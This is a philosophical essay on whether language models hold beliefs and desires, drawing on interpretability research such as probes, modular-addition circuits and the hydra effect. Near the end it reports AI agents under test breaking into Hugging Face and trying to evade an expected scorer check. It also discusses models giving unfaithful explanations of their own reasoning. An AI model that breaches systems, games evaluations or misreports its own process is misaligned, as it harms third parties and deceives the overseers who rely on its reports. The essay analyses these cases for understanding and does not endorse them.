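| Paris is not in France | false | true |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | false |

This probe classifies every positive statement correctly and every negative one incorrectly. It picks up real information in the activations, but that information is not about truth. The result is evidence against these probes, but it doesn't rule out a better representation of truth elsewhere in the model.

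*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. The state should be accurate, tracking what is true. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't treat a statement and its negation as both true. It should be uniform, so that the same way of reading it works for different subjects. And the model should use it to produce its answers. The probe in the table fails the coherence condition.

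Accuracy is the most awkward of these conditions, because beliefs can be false. Researchers usually train a truth probe on statements they have labelled as true or false. If the model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that correctly reports this belief will be scored as wrong, and training will push it towards something else that matches the facts. Chalmers makes the related point that we rarely know the truth outside artificial examples. One remedy is to require accuracy only on subjects where the model reliably gives right answers, and then use interventions to check what the same state does on other subjects.

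### From concepts to propositions and attitudes

Chalmers thinks finding concepts in a model is not enough to tell us what it believes or wants. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, if the Jacobian lens finds "spider", "legs" and "eight", we know these concepts are present, but not how the model relates them.

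Researchers have found states that represent whole propositions in some simple cases. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers changed the activations for one square from black to white, the model made moves that fit the altered board. "There is a black tile on e4" is a proposition, so the model uses a separate activation state with propositional content. But the researchers had to choose the propositions in advance, and a fixed board leaves no doubt about which colour goes with which square. Later work also suggests that the model plays by many local rules, some of which conflict, so its representation of the board may be less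 unified than the probe results suggest.

To represent ordinary sentences, a model needs a way to combine concepts. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Peru, a list of the four active concepts doesn't show who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that models mark concepts that belong together by giving them matching values in one part of the activations, called a binding subspace. Feng and colleagues (2024) used this to build a probe for propositions. It finds the names and countries, checks which ones match, and outputs propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This is a partial answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who said that a network could represent "John loves the girl" without being able to represent "the girl loves John". If the model can match any name with any country, it has parts that it can recombine. So far, the method works only for small artificial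 texts and for relations the researchers chose in advance.

The probe still doesn't show the model's attitude to the proposition. It may output that Greg lives in Italy whether the text is a news report, a story or somebody's wish. Chalmers notes that probing applies most naturally to belief-like states, and that it isn't obvious how to extend it to goals.

The best candidates for goal-like states come from experiments on rhyming poetry. Lindsey and colleagues found that after Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the next line. It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". In a similar experiment with the Jacobian lens, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed an earlier word in the line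 from "coming" to "morning". These states affect what the model writes before the rhyme, as a person's intention would. They can last for a whole line, but they are still activations, and researchers have found only a word in them, "rabbit", not the proposition that the line will end with it.

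## Whether different networks realise the same function in different ways

A second language model might also complete the sentence about Dallas with "Austin", but without representing Texas as an intermediate step. If two models do the same job in different ways, they are an example of multiple realisation, which Putnam and Fodor could illustrate only with octopuses, money and imagined machines. If the models work alike, the function might be identical to the same kind of network state in many models.

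### Possible variety and actual variety

A function is multiply realisable if different kinds of physical state could perform it, and multiply realised if different kinds actually do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, metaphysicians and cognitive scientists came to treat this distinction differently. Early identity theorists offered their view as an empirical hypothesis, so only actual creatures, or at least likely ones, could refute it. Many metaphysicians later decided that if pain is a certain brain state, it is necessarily that state. On this view, a merely possible silicon creature in pain is enough to refute the identity.

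Finding out whether psychology and neuroscience classify things differently requires actual cases. McGrath and Russin mention that defenders of the view that they do look for cases in convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals evolve similar abilities, and in the brain's capacity to reorganise itself. These cases have proved controversial, mainly because philosophers disagree about what would count as a genuine case.

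### Grain and corkscrews

Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple realizability revisited*, argue that much of the apparent variety in how brains realise the same mental state comes from describing minds coarsely and brains finely. We say that an octopus and a person are both hungry, ignoring how differently they behave when hungry, but then compare their brains in detail and find them very different. If we described hunger in as much detail as the brains, the octopus and the person would be in different psychological states, though a coarser description of their brains might put them in the same neural state. Neuroscientists already use something like this coarser description when they give the same name to a visual area in monkeys and in people.

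The blog post *What is "the grain problem"?* doubts that the metaphor of grain works for brains. We can easily describe a psychological ability more and more finely, from vision to colour vision to colour vision with three kinds of receptor, but it is much less clear what the matching series would be for cells and their components. The doubt is reasonable, and it is a reason to seek a better account of coarse neural kinds, but it does not show that there are none.

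Bechtel and Mundale also point out that knowing how the brain is organised has helped researchers work out how the mind is organised. McGrath and Russin think this doesn't count against multiple realisation. Someone learning chess by watching can get clues from the shapes of the pieces, even though the same game can be played with pieces of other shapes. They seem right about that, but their reply doesn't answer the complaint about grain, which is a separate argument.

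Lawrence Shapiro proposed a different test in "Multiple Realizations" (2000), under which two things count as different realisations only if they perform their function in different ways. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design count as the same realisation, because both metals are rigid and rigidity is all that matters for pulling a cork. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one count as different realisations, because the first works as a single lever and the second works by a toothed shaft and two gears.

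Shapiro turned this into a dilemma that resembles Kim's argument about jade. If two devices perform a function in the same way, there is only one realisation. If they perform it in very different ways, they probably have little in common except the function, and the laws that cover both will be few and dull. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* mentions a related worry that if all examples of memory are alike, they may share a neural property.

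In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro set out stricter conditions for multiple realisation. One science must classify two things as the same kind, and another must classify them as different kinds. The differences that separate them in the second science must be among the features that make them count as the same kind in the first. Those differences must also go beyond the variation that the first science already recognises within the kind.

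Polger and Shapiro discuss an experiment in which surgeons rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could still see, though less sharply than normal ones, and the rewired area developed some of the organisation of ordinary visual cortex. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the similarities and differences between the two brain areas matched those between the ferrets' sight and normal sight, so the experiment is not a clear case of the same function being realised in two ways. They accept that there are some genuine cases, but think they are much rarer than philosophers assumed.

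Defenders can reply that we don't have to sort minds and brains at the same grain. Daniel Weiskopf, quoted in Rupert's *Mixed-grain Property Collaboration* (2022), says that they need a principled reason for using different schemes. They would have one if each scheme supported predictions that the other misses. On this reply, the woman's belief about rain can be one kind of state for a psychologist and several for a neuroscientist, without either having chosen a grain to suit an argument.

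By these criteria, some differences between artificial networks do not make them different realisations. Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units, for example, compute the answer in the same way, just as steel and aluminium corkscrews remove a cork in the same way. To establish a second realisation, researchers have to show that the networks compute the answer in different ways.

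### Adding on a clock face

Researchers have studied modular addition most closely. It is the arithmetic of a clock, in which the sum starts again from zero each time it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, or 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right.

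The researchers concluded that the network had learned to add by rotation. On a clock face, 10 is a turn of 300° and 3 is a turn of 90°. Together they make 390°, which is equivalent to 30°, or one o'clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with adding lengths along a line, as on a slide rule, where the total does not wrap around to the start.

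The network stores each number $a$ as the pair $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$, where $w$ is a fixed angle. It can then combine two numbers by the identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

and give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$. The score is 1, the highest possible, when $c$ is the right answer. But if $w$ is $\tfrac{1}{113}$ of a full turn, the number next to the right answer scores 0.998, which is almost as good. The network gets round this by using several circles at once, with $w$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times that angle. If the five scores count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and its neighbour gets about −2.

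The network did no better than guessing when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, but removing the other 95% of frequencies left it doing slightly better than with all of them intact. This is good evidence that the network uses the circles, though the identities are not the only way to get from two points on a circle to their sum.

### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called the rotation method the clock and described a different method. The researchers trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention layers and some whose attention could not vary with the input. The networks with fixed attention also placed the numbers on circles, but they seemed to take the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, instead of adding the angles.

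On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoints of all pairs of hours that add up to 1 lie on a single line through the centre. A midpoint can be on either side of the centre, but doubling its angle gives the same result.

| Sum | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre | Direction doubled | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 195° | 0.97 | 30° | 1 |
| 5 + 8 | 195° | 0.71 | 30° | 1 |
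| 10 + 3 | 15° | 0.26 | 30° | 1 |
| 10 + 4 | none | 0 | none | cannot tell |

The lines for the different answers cut the circle into slices, hence the name. The last row shows the method's weakness. Ten and four are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, as it is for every other opposite pair, whatever the answer. The score for an answer $c$ is roughly

$$\left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

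which is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and the network again relies on several circles to cover one another's weak spots. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A clock network with three circles got all of them right.

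The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. Networks shifted from one method to the other as the researchers strengthened the attention, and some seemed to use both. Networks also used other methods. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly placed the numbers on circles.

By Shapiro's test, the clock and pizza methods seem to realise the same function in different ways, as a waiter's corkscrew and a winged one do. The clock method has to multiply its inputs, whereas the pizza method needs only absolute values, which simple units can easily compute. The two methods also perform poorly on different sums.

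### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 dispute this. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are both versions of one method, based on an old theorem about remainders. To find 10 + 3 modulo 12, you can divide the sum, 13, by 3 and by 4. The remainder is 1 both times. On the clock face, the numbers that leave 1 when divided by 3 are 1, 4, 7 and 10, and those that leave 1 when divided by 4 are 1, 5 and 9. Only 1 is on both lists, so the answer is 1.

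A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split up like this, but McCracken and colleagues found that networks do something similar. Each unit responds to a set of numbers that are close together on one of the circles, and the right answer is the number that enough of these sets contain. In networks without attention, the researchers could replace every unit with a simple wave without losing accuracy. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order, one using a linked list and the other a queue.

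Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock, though possible in theory, doesn't arise in practice. In a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, they found that a group of first-layer units formed a disc, as in a pizza network. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Units in the supposed clocks and pizzas responded to pairs of numbers in almost indistinguishable ways. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding or mixing them first, instead formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. Projecting the torus into fewer dimensions produces the disc, so the researchers count both as members of one class.

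The discovery of a disc inside a supposed clock corrects a mistake about a mechanism. It is as if someone opened up a winged corkscrew and found a single lever. If it holds up, one celebrated case of multiple realisation was never a case at all, at least in the first layer. (McCracken and colleagues found that later layers of transformers contain combined waves that networks without attention mostly do without, so the designs may still differ further on.)

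The dispute about octopuses arises again over whether to count the disc and the torus as one class. The responses of networks with a disc weaken when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, while those of networks with a torus hardly weaken at all. We have reason to treat them as two mechanisms if we want to know which sums a damaged network will get wrong, but as one if we want to know how networks get from remainders to answers. McCracken and colleagues complain that researchers have looked for universal structure in networks without saying at what level of abstraction they expect to find it. Bechtel and Mundale similarly accused philosophers of ignoring the purposes for which we classify brains and minds.

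Both sides can also use another of McCracken and colleagues' results. In clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, the number of frequencies a network uses grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. This law isn't true by definition, so it is awkward for Shapiro's claim that different realisations share only dull laws. He could answer that the networks obey the same law because they work in the same way. The law has at least one clear exception. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable encoding of its inputs uses every available frequency (29 when the modulus is 59).

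Apparent variety can also come from the tools researchers use. Networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime seemed to need nearly every frequency, as if their method were much messier than that of networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting with $3^0$. We can multiply 2 by 6 by adding their exponents, since $3^2 \times 3^3 = 3^5$, which is 5. With the numbers in this order, the network turns out to use a few frequencies and to multiply by adding exponents.

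### Whether bigger networks grow more alike

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks become more alike as they grow, even when some are trained on pictures and others on text. They compared models by checking which items in a set of captioned pictures each model places close together. Better language models matched vision models more closely. They suggested that all the models are approaching one representation of the world, which produces both the pictures and the words. The match reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

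Jha and colleagues, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), offered stronger evidence from text models by translating one model's representations into another's without any examples of the same text in both. Gröger and colleagues, however, argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some similarity scores rise simply because larger networks have more units and layers. After they corrected for this, most of the similarity in overall structure disappeared, but the models still tended to place the same items near each other.

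Even complete agreement about neighbours would not show that two models compute in the same way. Two people can agree that Dallas is more like Houston than like Paris, even if one learned this from maps and the other from novels, and they may work out answers to questions about Texas in quite different ways. The modular-addition networks are more informative because researchers compared the steps the networks take to reach an answer.

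### A second route in the same network

One network may also have two ways of doing the same thing. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed the contribution of one attention layer while a language model was recalling a fact. A later attention layer often then contributed more towards the right answer. Some of the last layers, which normally lower the probability of the most likely word, lowered it less. The model had not learned this from dropout, a training method that switches off units at random so that a network learns to work without them.

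A language model can therefore be like Inspector Clouseau, who had a second belief that could lead him to the same conclusion. If removing a part leaves the model's answer unchanged, that part may still have contributed to the original answer, because another part can take over when it is removed.

Not all such repair is a second realisation, though. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found that part of it comes from a final step that rescales the activations. When one contribution disappears, this step automatically enlarges the others. By Shapiro's test, enlarging them is not a new way of recalling a fact. A later layer that retrieves the answer from other information would be a much better candidate for a second realisation.

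### Comparing two networks without explaining either

Researchers usually have to work out how each network does a task before they can say whether two networks do it the same way. Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva try to avoid this step in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They start from the principle that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

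In one test, researchers make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. The score is 0 if its own variant is always the closer match, and 1 if the other network is closer half the time, in which case the two networks count as working alike.

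The researchers checked the method on networks whose workings they already knew. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the procedures sort the list and two look for duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same procedure got high scores. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and a sorting network paired with a counting network scored 0.01.

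Sun and Toneva then tested language models on the same kind of task as the story of Juana, Kristi and the mango, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the circuits find the name in different ways, this is actual multiple realisation of a small linguistic skill, in models that all learned from text.

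The score of 0.43 shows that the method doesn't settle how fine-grained the comparison should be. Sorting a list upwards and sorting it downwards are partly alike, and no experiment can determine whether they are alike enough to count as equivalent. Sun and Toneva accept that an interpretation is always relative to a chosen level of abstraction, and say that defining equivalence without specifying a level gives absurd results. Once a level is chosen, though, the comparison is empirical, and its result can surprise the people who chose the level.

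### Doing without levels

Rupert thinks we should stop talking about multiple realisation, because the idea assumes that the sciences are arranged in layers. Real scientific models mix things of different sizes. For example, a model of the body's daily rhythm may include the chemistry inside a neuron and the signals between neurons, and the scientists who use it don't worry about which level it belongs to. Polger and Shapiro's conditions still involve comparing two separate systems of classification, so he thinks they have the same problem.

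Rupert suggests that some properties are *multiply explainable*, which he offers in place of multiple realisation. A property is multiply explainable if a model that mentions it succeeds in several cases, and we need different explanations of why it succeeds in each. For example, we can predict what many networks will do by saying that they add modulo 59. We might explain why this works by a disc in one network and by a torus in another, without deciding which description is higher-level.

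This fits the practice of interpretability researchers, who freely mix talk of single units, circles and whole answers. But we still need a standard for when two explanations differ, which is the question of grain again. Rupert accepts that the standard varies with context. He also admits that many philosophers would call his view of the properties in sciences such as psychology eliminativist, though he resists the label. So his proposal gives less support to a defender of beliefs than Fodor's did.

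### How much variety psychology needs

Defenders of an independent psychology need very little actual variety in how a function is realised, since Putnam's peg argument involved only one peg and the case of monkey A only one brain.

Actual variety matters for the more practical question of whether scientists could do psychology using only neural categories. If every known animal and machine recalled facts by the same mechanism, Fodor could still say that other mechanisms are possible. But scientists would have an informative description that covered all the known cases, and little reason to think that neuroscience couldn't account for the psychological category.

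If different networks converge on the same way of realising a function, that would help Lewis and Kim, because their identities would hold for larger populations, perhaps for every network that learns a given task. But the modular-addition networks are alike in the shape of their activations, which would be the same on any make of chip. Fodor could call that shape a psychological kind that different hardware realises. A reductionist who identifies adding modulo 59 with using such a shape has reduced one abstract description to a more detailed abstract description, but has not yet reduced either to physics.

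This result counts more against the eliminativists. The disc is the sort of feature that Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought networks with different weights would not share. Researchers found it in hundreds of such networks, and they can describe it without mentioning what the networks are for. Adding on a clock face is very different from believing that dogs have fur, but the shared disc shows that different weights are no evidence that two networks have nothing in common.

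## What belief-and-desire explanations add to the study of language models

Suppose researchers knew every weight and activation in a language model and could calculate every answer it would give. Adding that the model believed Dallas was in Texas, or wanted to please the user, would not improve those calculations. A defender of belief-and-desire explanations therefore has to identify some other use for them.

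### What a complete calculation leaves out

Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better. But he is an explanatory pluralist, meaning he thinks most things have several good explanations, and he sees three weaknesses in a purely algorithmic explanation. People may find it very hard to grasp, it may predict what the system does without explaining why, and it may miss generalisations.

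The first weakness comes partly from the limits of our own understanding, and better tools for summarising computations might remove it. The second matters only if the model has reasons. A physical explanation of a storm is not incomplete for leaving out reasons, because a storm has none. The two sides disagree about whether the model has any.

We can use beliefs and desires to generalise about a model's behaviour without assuming that the model has reasons. Suppose a model is helping someone write a program, and we say that it assumes the program is for Linux. From that one statement, we can predict which file paths and installation commands it will use, and what it will change if the user mentions that she has a Mac. The full calculation also gives each of these results, but separately, so a reader could miss what they have in common. Dennett's Martians missed a real pattern in the stockbroker's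 behaviour in the same way. The advantage exists only if the model's behaviour is consistent enough to have such a pattern.

Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would use the computational facts about a model to list its attitudes as they changed. During a game of chess, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or pigs can fly, along with endless similar claims. Chalmers suggests recording only momentary attitudes, or only the most important ones. A fuller log would also record which attitudes led to which others and what mechanism produced each. Researchers do not yet have a broad and reliable way to log thoughts.

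### Attitudes without minds

Chalmers speaks of "generalised" propositional attitudes to avoid seeming to imply that a language model has a mind, since people usually think of beliefs and desires as mental states. Generalised attitudes include the models, goals and probabilities that engineers already ascribe to AI systems, and they need not match any everyday category. Their contents need not be like sentences. A mouse's inner map of its surroundings counts, because it can be accurate or inaccurate. Even a thermostat qualifies, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of 70.

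Chalmers similarly introduces the term "quasi-belief" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. He offers this only as a definition, so he can say that language models have quasi-beliefs and leave open whether they have beliefs.

One objection to Chalmers's definition of quasi-belief is that it keeps the vocabulary of belief without ascribing any mental states. Paul Churchland's alchemist similarly saved his vocabulary by redefining it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, argues that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects to interpretivism, the view that to have mental states is to be interpretable as having them, because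 it ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. Chalmers's definition avoids DeVita's objection because it ascribes no mental states, but Congdon finds it unsatisfying for the same reason.

The alchemist's new definition added nothing to what was known about metals. A generalised attitude is sometimes more informative. Saying that a model takes a program to be for Linux adds a good deal, whereas saying that a thermostat has the goal of 70 degrees adds almost nothing to saying that it turns on the heating below 70.

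Familiar words like "belief" can also mislead us, because we expect a quasi-belief to have all the effects a belief would have in a person. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in a model's activations, the model named a French author but kept writing in Spanish. Chalmers agrees that much of human psychology may not apply to AI systems, but he keeps one principle, that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it wants, because he thinks this is part of what believing and wanting are.

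His view is closer to eliminativism than his vocabulary suggests. He allows that belief and desire may be crude categories and that better ones may replace them, but he expects any replacements to still include representations of the world and goals. An eliminativist who accepted that would disagree with him only about what to call them.

### Evidence for and against

Goldstein and Levinstein think that whether language models have beliefs and desires, and not just representations, depends on whether their writing is stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find the way models play games suggestive but not decisive. They also mention Cappelen and Dever (2025), who argue more directly that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Anyone persuaded by Block will need a further argument, since his imaginary conversation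 machine could do both.

The case is easier to make for language agents, which are programs that give a language model a memory and a routine for making plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent keeps a written record of what it observes. It uses the language model to rate the importance of these memories, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day. One agent started with the written goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do there and included their suggestions. It would be hard to explain how these conversations were connected without mentioning the goal.

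Unlike Network A, these agents store the best candidates for their beliefs as separate sentences in a file. A researcher can delete one sentence and leave the rest, or check which ones the program retrieved before it made a plan. If Inspector Clouseau were such an agent, a researcher could check whether he had retrieved the sentence about the train or the one about the hotel. But a sentence in the file has no effect until the language model reads it, and its effect then depends on weights that don't divide as neatly into separate beliefs.

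The computer scientist Murray Shanahan warns against describing language models in terms of beliefs and desires. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, reports his view that someone who asks a model for the capital of the Netherlands is really asking which word is most likely to come next, given the statistics of the training text. On this view, we shouldn't credit the model with knowing any geography. Van Dijk replies that a simple training task can still produce complex representations, such as the grammatical structures that researchers have found in models trained only to predict words. Similarly, natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, but most of our thoughts are about other things. The reply shows that we can't infer what a model represents from its training task alone, but it doesn't establish that the model has beliefs.

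*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a more practical reason for caution. We can infer that a dog heading for the kitchen believes there is food there because we know roughly what dogs want. We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so we can't infer its beliefs from its behaviour in the same way. A chat model's actions are also hard to separate from its words. When a man says the ice is safe but won't step on it, we go by what he does, but when a chat model contradicts itself, we have no separate action to help us decide between its statements. Models that operate software or write and run code may provide better evidence, because their actions can conflict with their words.

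Models also give different answers to the same question depending on its wording. Chalmers thinks this is evidence that a model lacks particular beliefs, not that it has none. If a model gives the same answer however you ask, that suggests it has a belief, whether true or false. If its answer changes with the wording, it probably has no stable belief, though it may make a judgement each time. Schwitzgebel describes people in a similar condition as "in-between believing". To show that language models have no beliefs at all, a sceptic would need to show that their answers are unstable on nearly every subject.

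### What the whole agent is

Some of the inconsistency in a network's output disappears if we don't attribute all of it to a single believer. "Role Play with Large Language Models" (Shanahan et al., 2023) describes a model that claims to have thought of an object and invites the user to guess it by asking questions. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well, so apparently it had never settled on one. (A model that wrote its choice in private notes before the game would have settled on one.) Shanahan and his co-authors suggest thinking of such a system as playing a character.

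The believer might therefore be the network, a single conversation, or a character within it. Suppose a user asks a model to speak as a medieval astronomer, and the astronomer says the Sun goes round the Earth. Predicting the next answer requires knowing what the astronomer believes. If we want to predict what the model will say after the user ends the game, we need to know what the network has stored about the solar system and that the user had asked it to pretend. These descriptions don't conflict as long as we say whether each is about the network, the conversation, or the character.

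Chalmers considers several other candidates for what we talk to, including the hardware. But a company may process successive messages on different machines, so no single machine has to take part in the whole conversation. He concludes that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a "thread", the series of processing steps that passes the conversation along. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this to an online shopping cart, which keeps your items until you come back even though no single machine has to hold it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects the idea, which he associates with Derek Parfit's views on personal identity. *The Artificial Self* argues that we can coherently draw an AI's boundaries in several ways, including around the model, an instance of it, or a persona.

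Whether we attribute beliefs to the network or to a conversation thread affects where to look for lasting beliefs. If you tell a model that your sister is called Maria, its weights don't change, but the name stays in the text of the conversation, where the model can use it in later replies. A thread can therefore have a lasting belief that is not in the weights, while a belief in the weights is common to every conversation that uses them. Treating the network as a character's brain is also misleading, because one network can produce thousands of characters at once.

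### A model that says it carried the one

In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model added 36 and 59. One route estimated the total at about 92. Another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these give 95, the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

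The model's statement that it "carried the one" describes a step between the question and the answer, so it competes with the researchers' account of the circuit. It can't be defended as a higher-level explanation, as an explanation by reasons can. "It added the two numbers" is a higher-level explanation, because both methods are ways of adding. The two methods also predict different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 will get 85. A system that combines a last digit with an estimate could also get 105, if its estimate were too high.

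The model's explanation seems to be false as a report of what happened, but it still justifies the answer, because it shows why 95 is right. To defend it as a report, someone would have to find a state in the network that functions as a carried 1 and show that the model uses it.

The same words could be true if the model wrote out its working before answering, because "carry the 1" would then be part of the text from which it produced the answer. Chalmers makes a related distinction between systems that use their written reasoning to reach an answer and systems that don't. He notes that even when models do reason in writing, what they write is often inaccurate or incomplete, and he cites Turpin and colleagues (2023). In one of their experiments, the correct option in every worked example was (A). Models then tended to choose (A) for new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the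 pattern.

People do something very similar. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves by guessing at a plausible cause, as an outsider would. The model may have learned its explanation of addition from people's written descriptions of the school method, separately from learning how to add.

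A model's false explanation of its own behavior isn't evidence that it has no beliefs or desires, just as the shoppers' false explanations weren't evidence that they had none. It does show that we shouldn't treat what a model says about itself as a description of its mechanism. We can also ask whether the model believes that it carried the 1. If it does, that belief should affect other things, such as which sums it expects to find difficult. If the belief doesn't seem to affect anything else, the model may only have learned what people usually say.

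### What motivated the agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said the agents' goal was to steal the test answers. The research organisation METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents instead seemed mainly motivated by wanting to understand how the automated scorer worked.

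Either motive would explain the break-in, so METR had to rely on what else the agents did and wrote. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their written reasoning. Many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for legitimate solutions. Their interest in Hugging Face fell when they found nothing useful about the scorer, which also fits METR's account, although many runs ended at about the same time.

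Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning beliefs. Their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and they worked hard to get round this check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set one up. If so, the agents' false belief about the scorer can explain their behaviour, but the way the scorer actually worked can't. An algorithmic explanation would also need some internal state that represented the check.

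METR's evidence is limited because its investigators could not run the main model involved and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the records. The agents under investigation wrote down their reasoning before they acted, and that reasoning fed into their actions. It is therefore better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterwards, but it may still leave out what mattered most. It is also unclear whose motive this was. About 700 agents took part, and METR thinks some of their willingness came from a general inclination to help other agents, so some may have helped with the project without sharing its purpose.

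Researchers could get some evidence about the motive by looking for an internal state that represents the scorer when an agent decides to join in, then suppressing that state to see whether the decision changes. They could also rerun the agents after telling them truthfully that nobody would check how they got their answers. If METR is right about the motive, the agents' interest in the scorer should fall sharply. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to trace where a motive came from by searching the training data for similar incidents and testing the effect of removing parts of it.

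The right remedy also depends on the motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers a model that has done something destructive. A simple filter that blocks such actions until a user approves them should be enough if the model was merely confused, but a model deliberately working against its developers would get around it. Anthropic blamed incidents with its own models on both recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Clearer evidence might correct biased reasoning, but a reckless model could understand the evidence and carry on.

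### A test both sides could accept

Each of these explanations makes predictions, so an eliminativist and a defender of beliefs and desires could agree to test them against other explanations. The alternatives would have to be about equally simple, because a complete calculation from the weights would predict the model's behavior better than any short description. They might compare an explanation that cites a belief with a statement about which words usually occur together in the training text, or with a short summary of a circuit, like the one for addition.

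Each side would write its explanation in, say, a hundred words, and use it to assign probabilities to what the model will do in new situations. The situations should include some where the explanations disagree. If an explanation gives probability $p_i$ to what actually happens in situation $i$, its score is

$$-\sum_i \log_2 p_i$$

and a lower score is better. Suppose there are a hundred situations with two possible outcomes each. An explanation that makes every prediction with 90% confidence, and is right 90 times, scores about 47. One that makes every prediction with 70% confidence, and is right 70 times, scores about 88. Tossing a coin would score 100.

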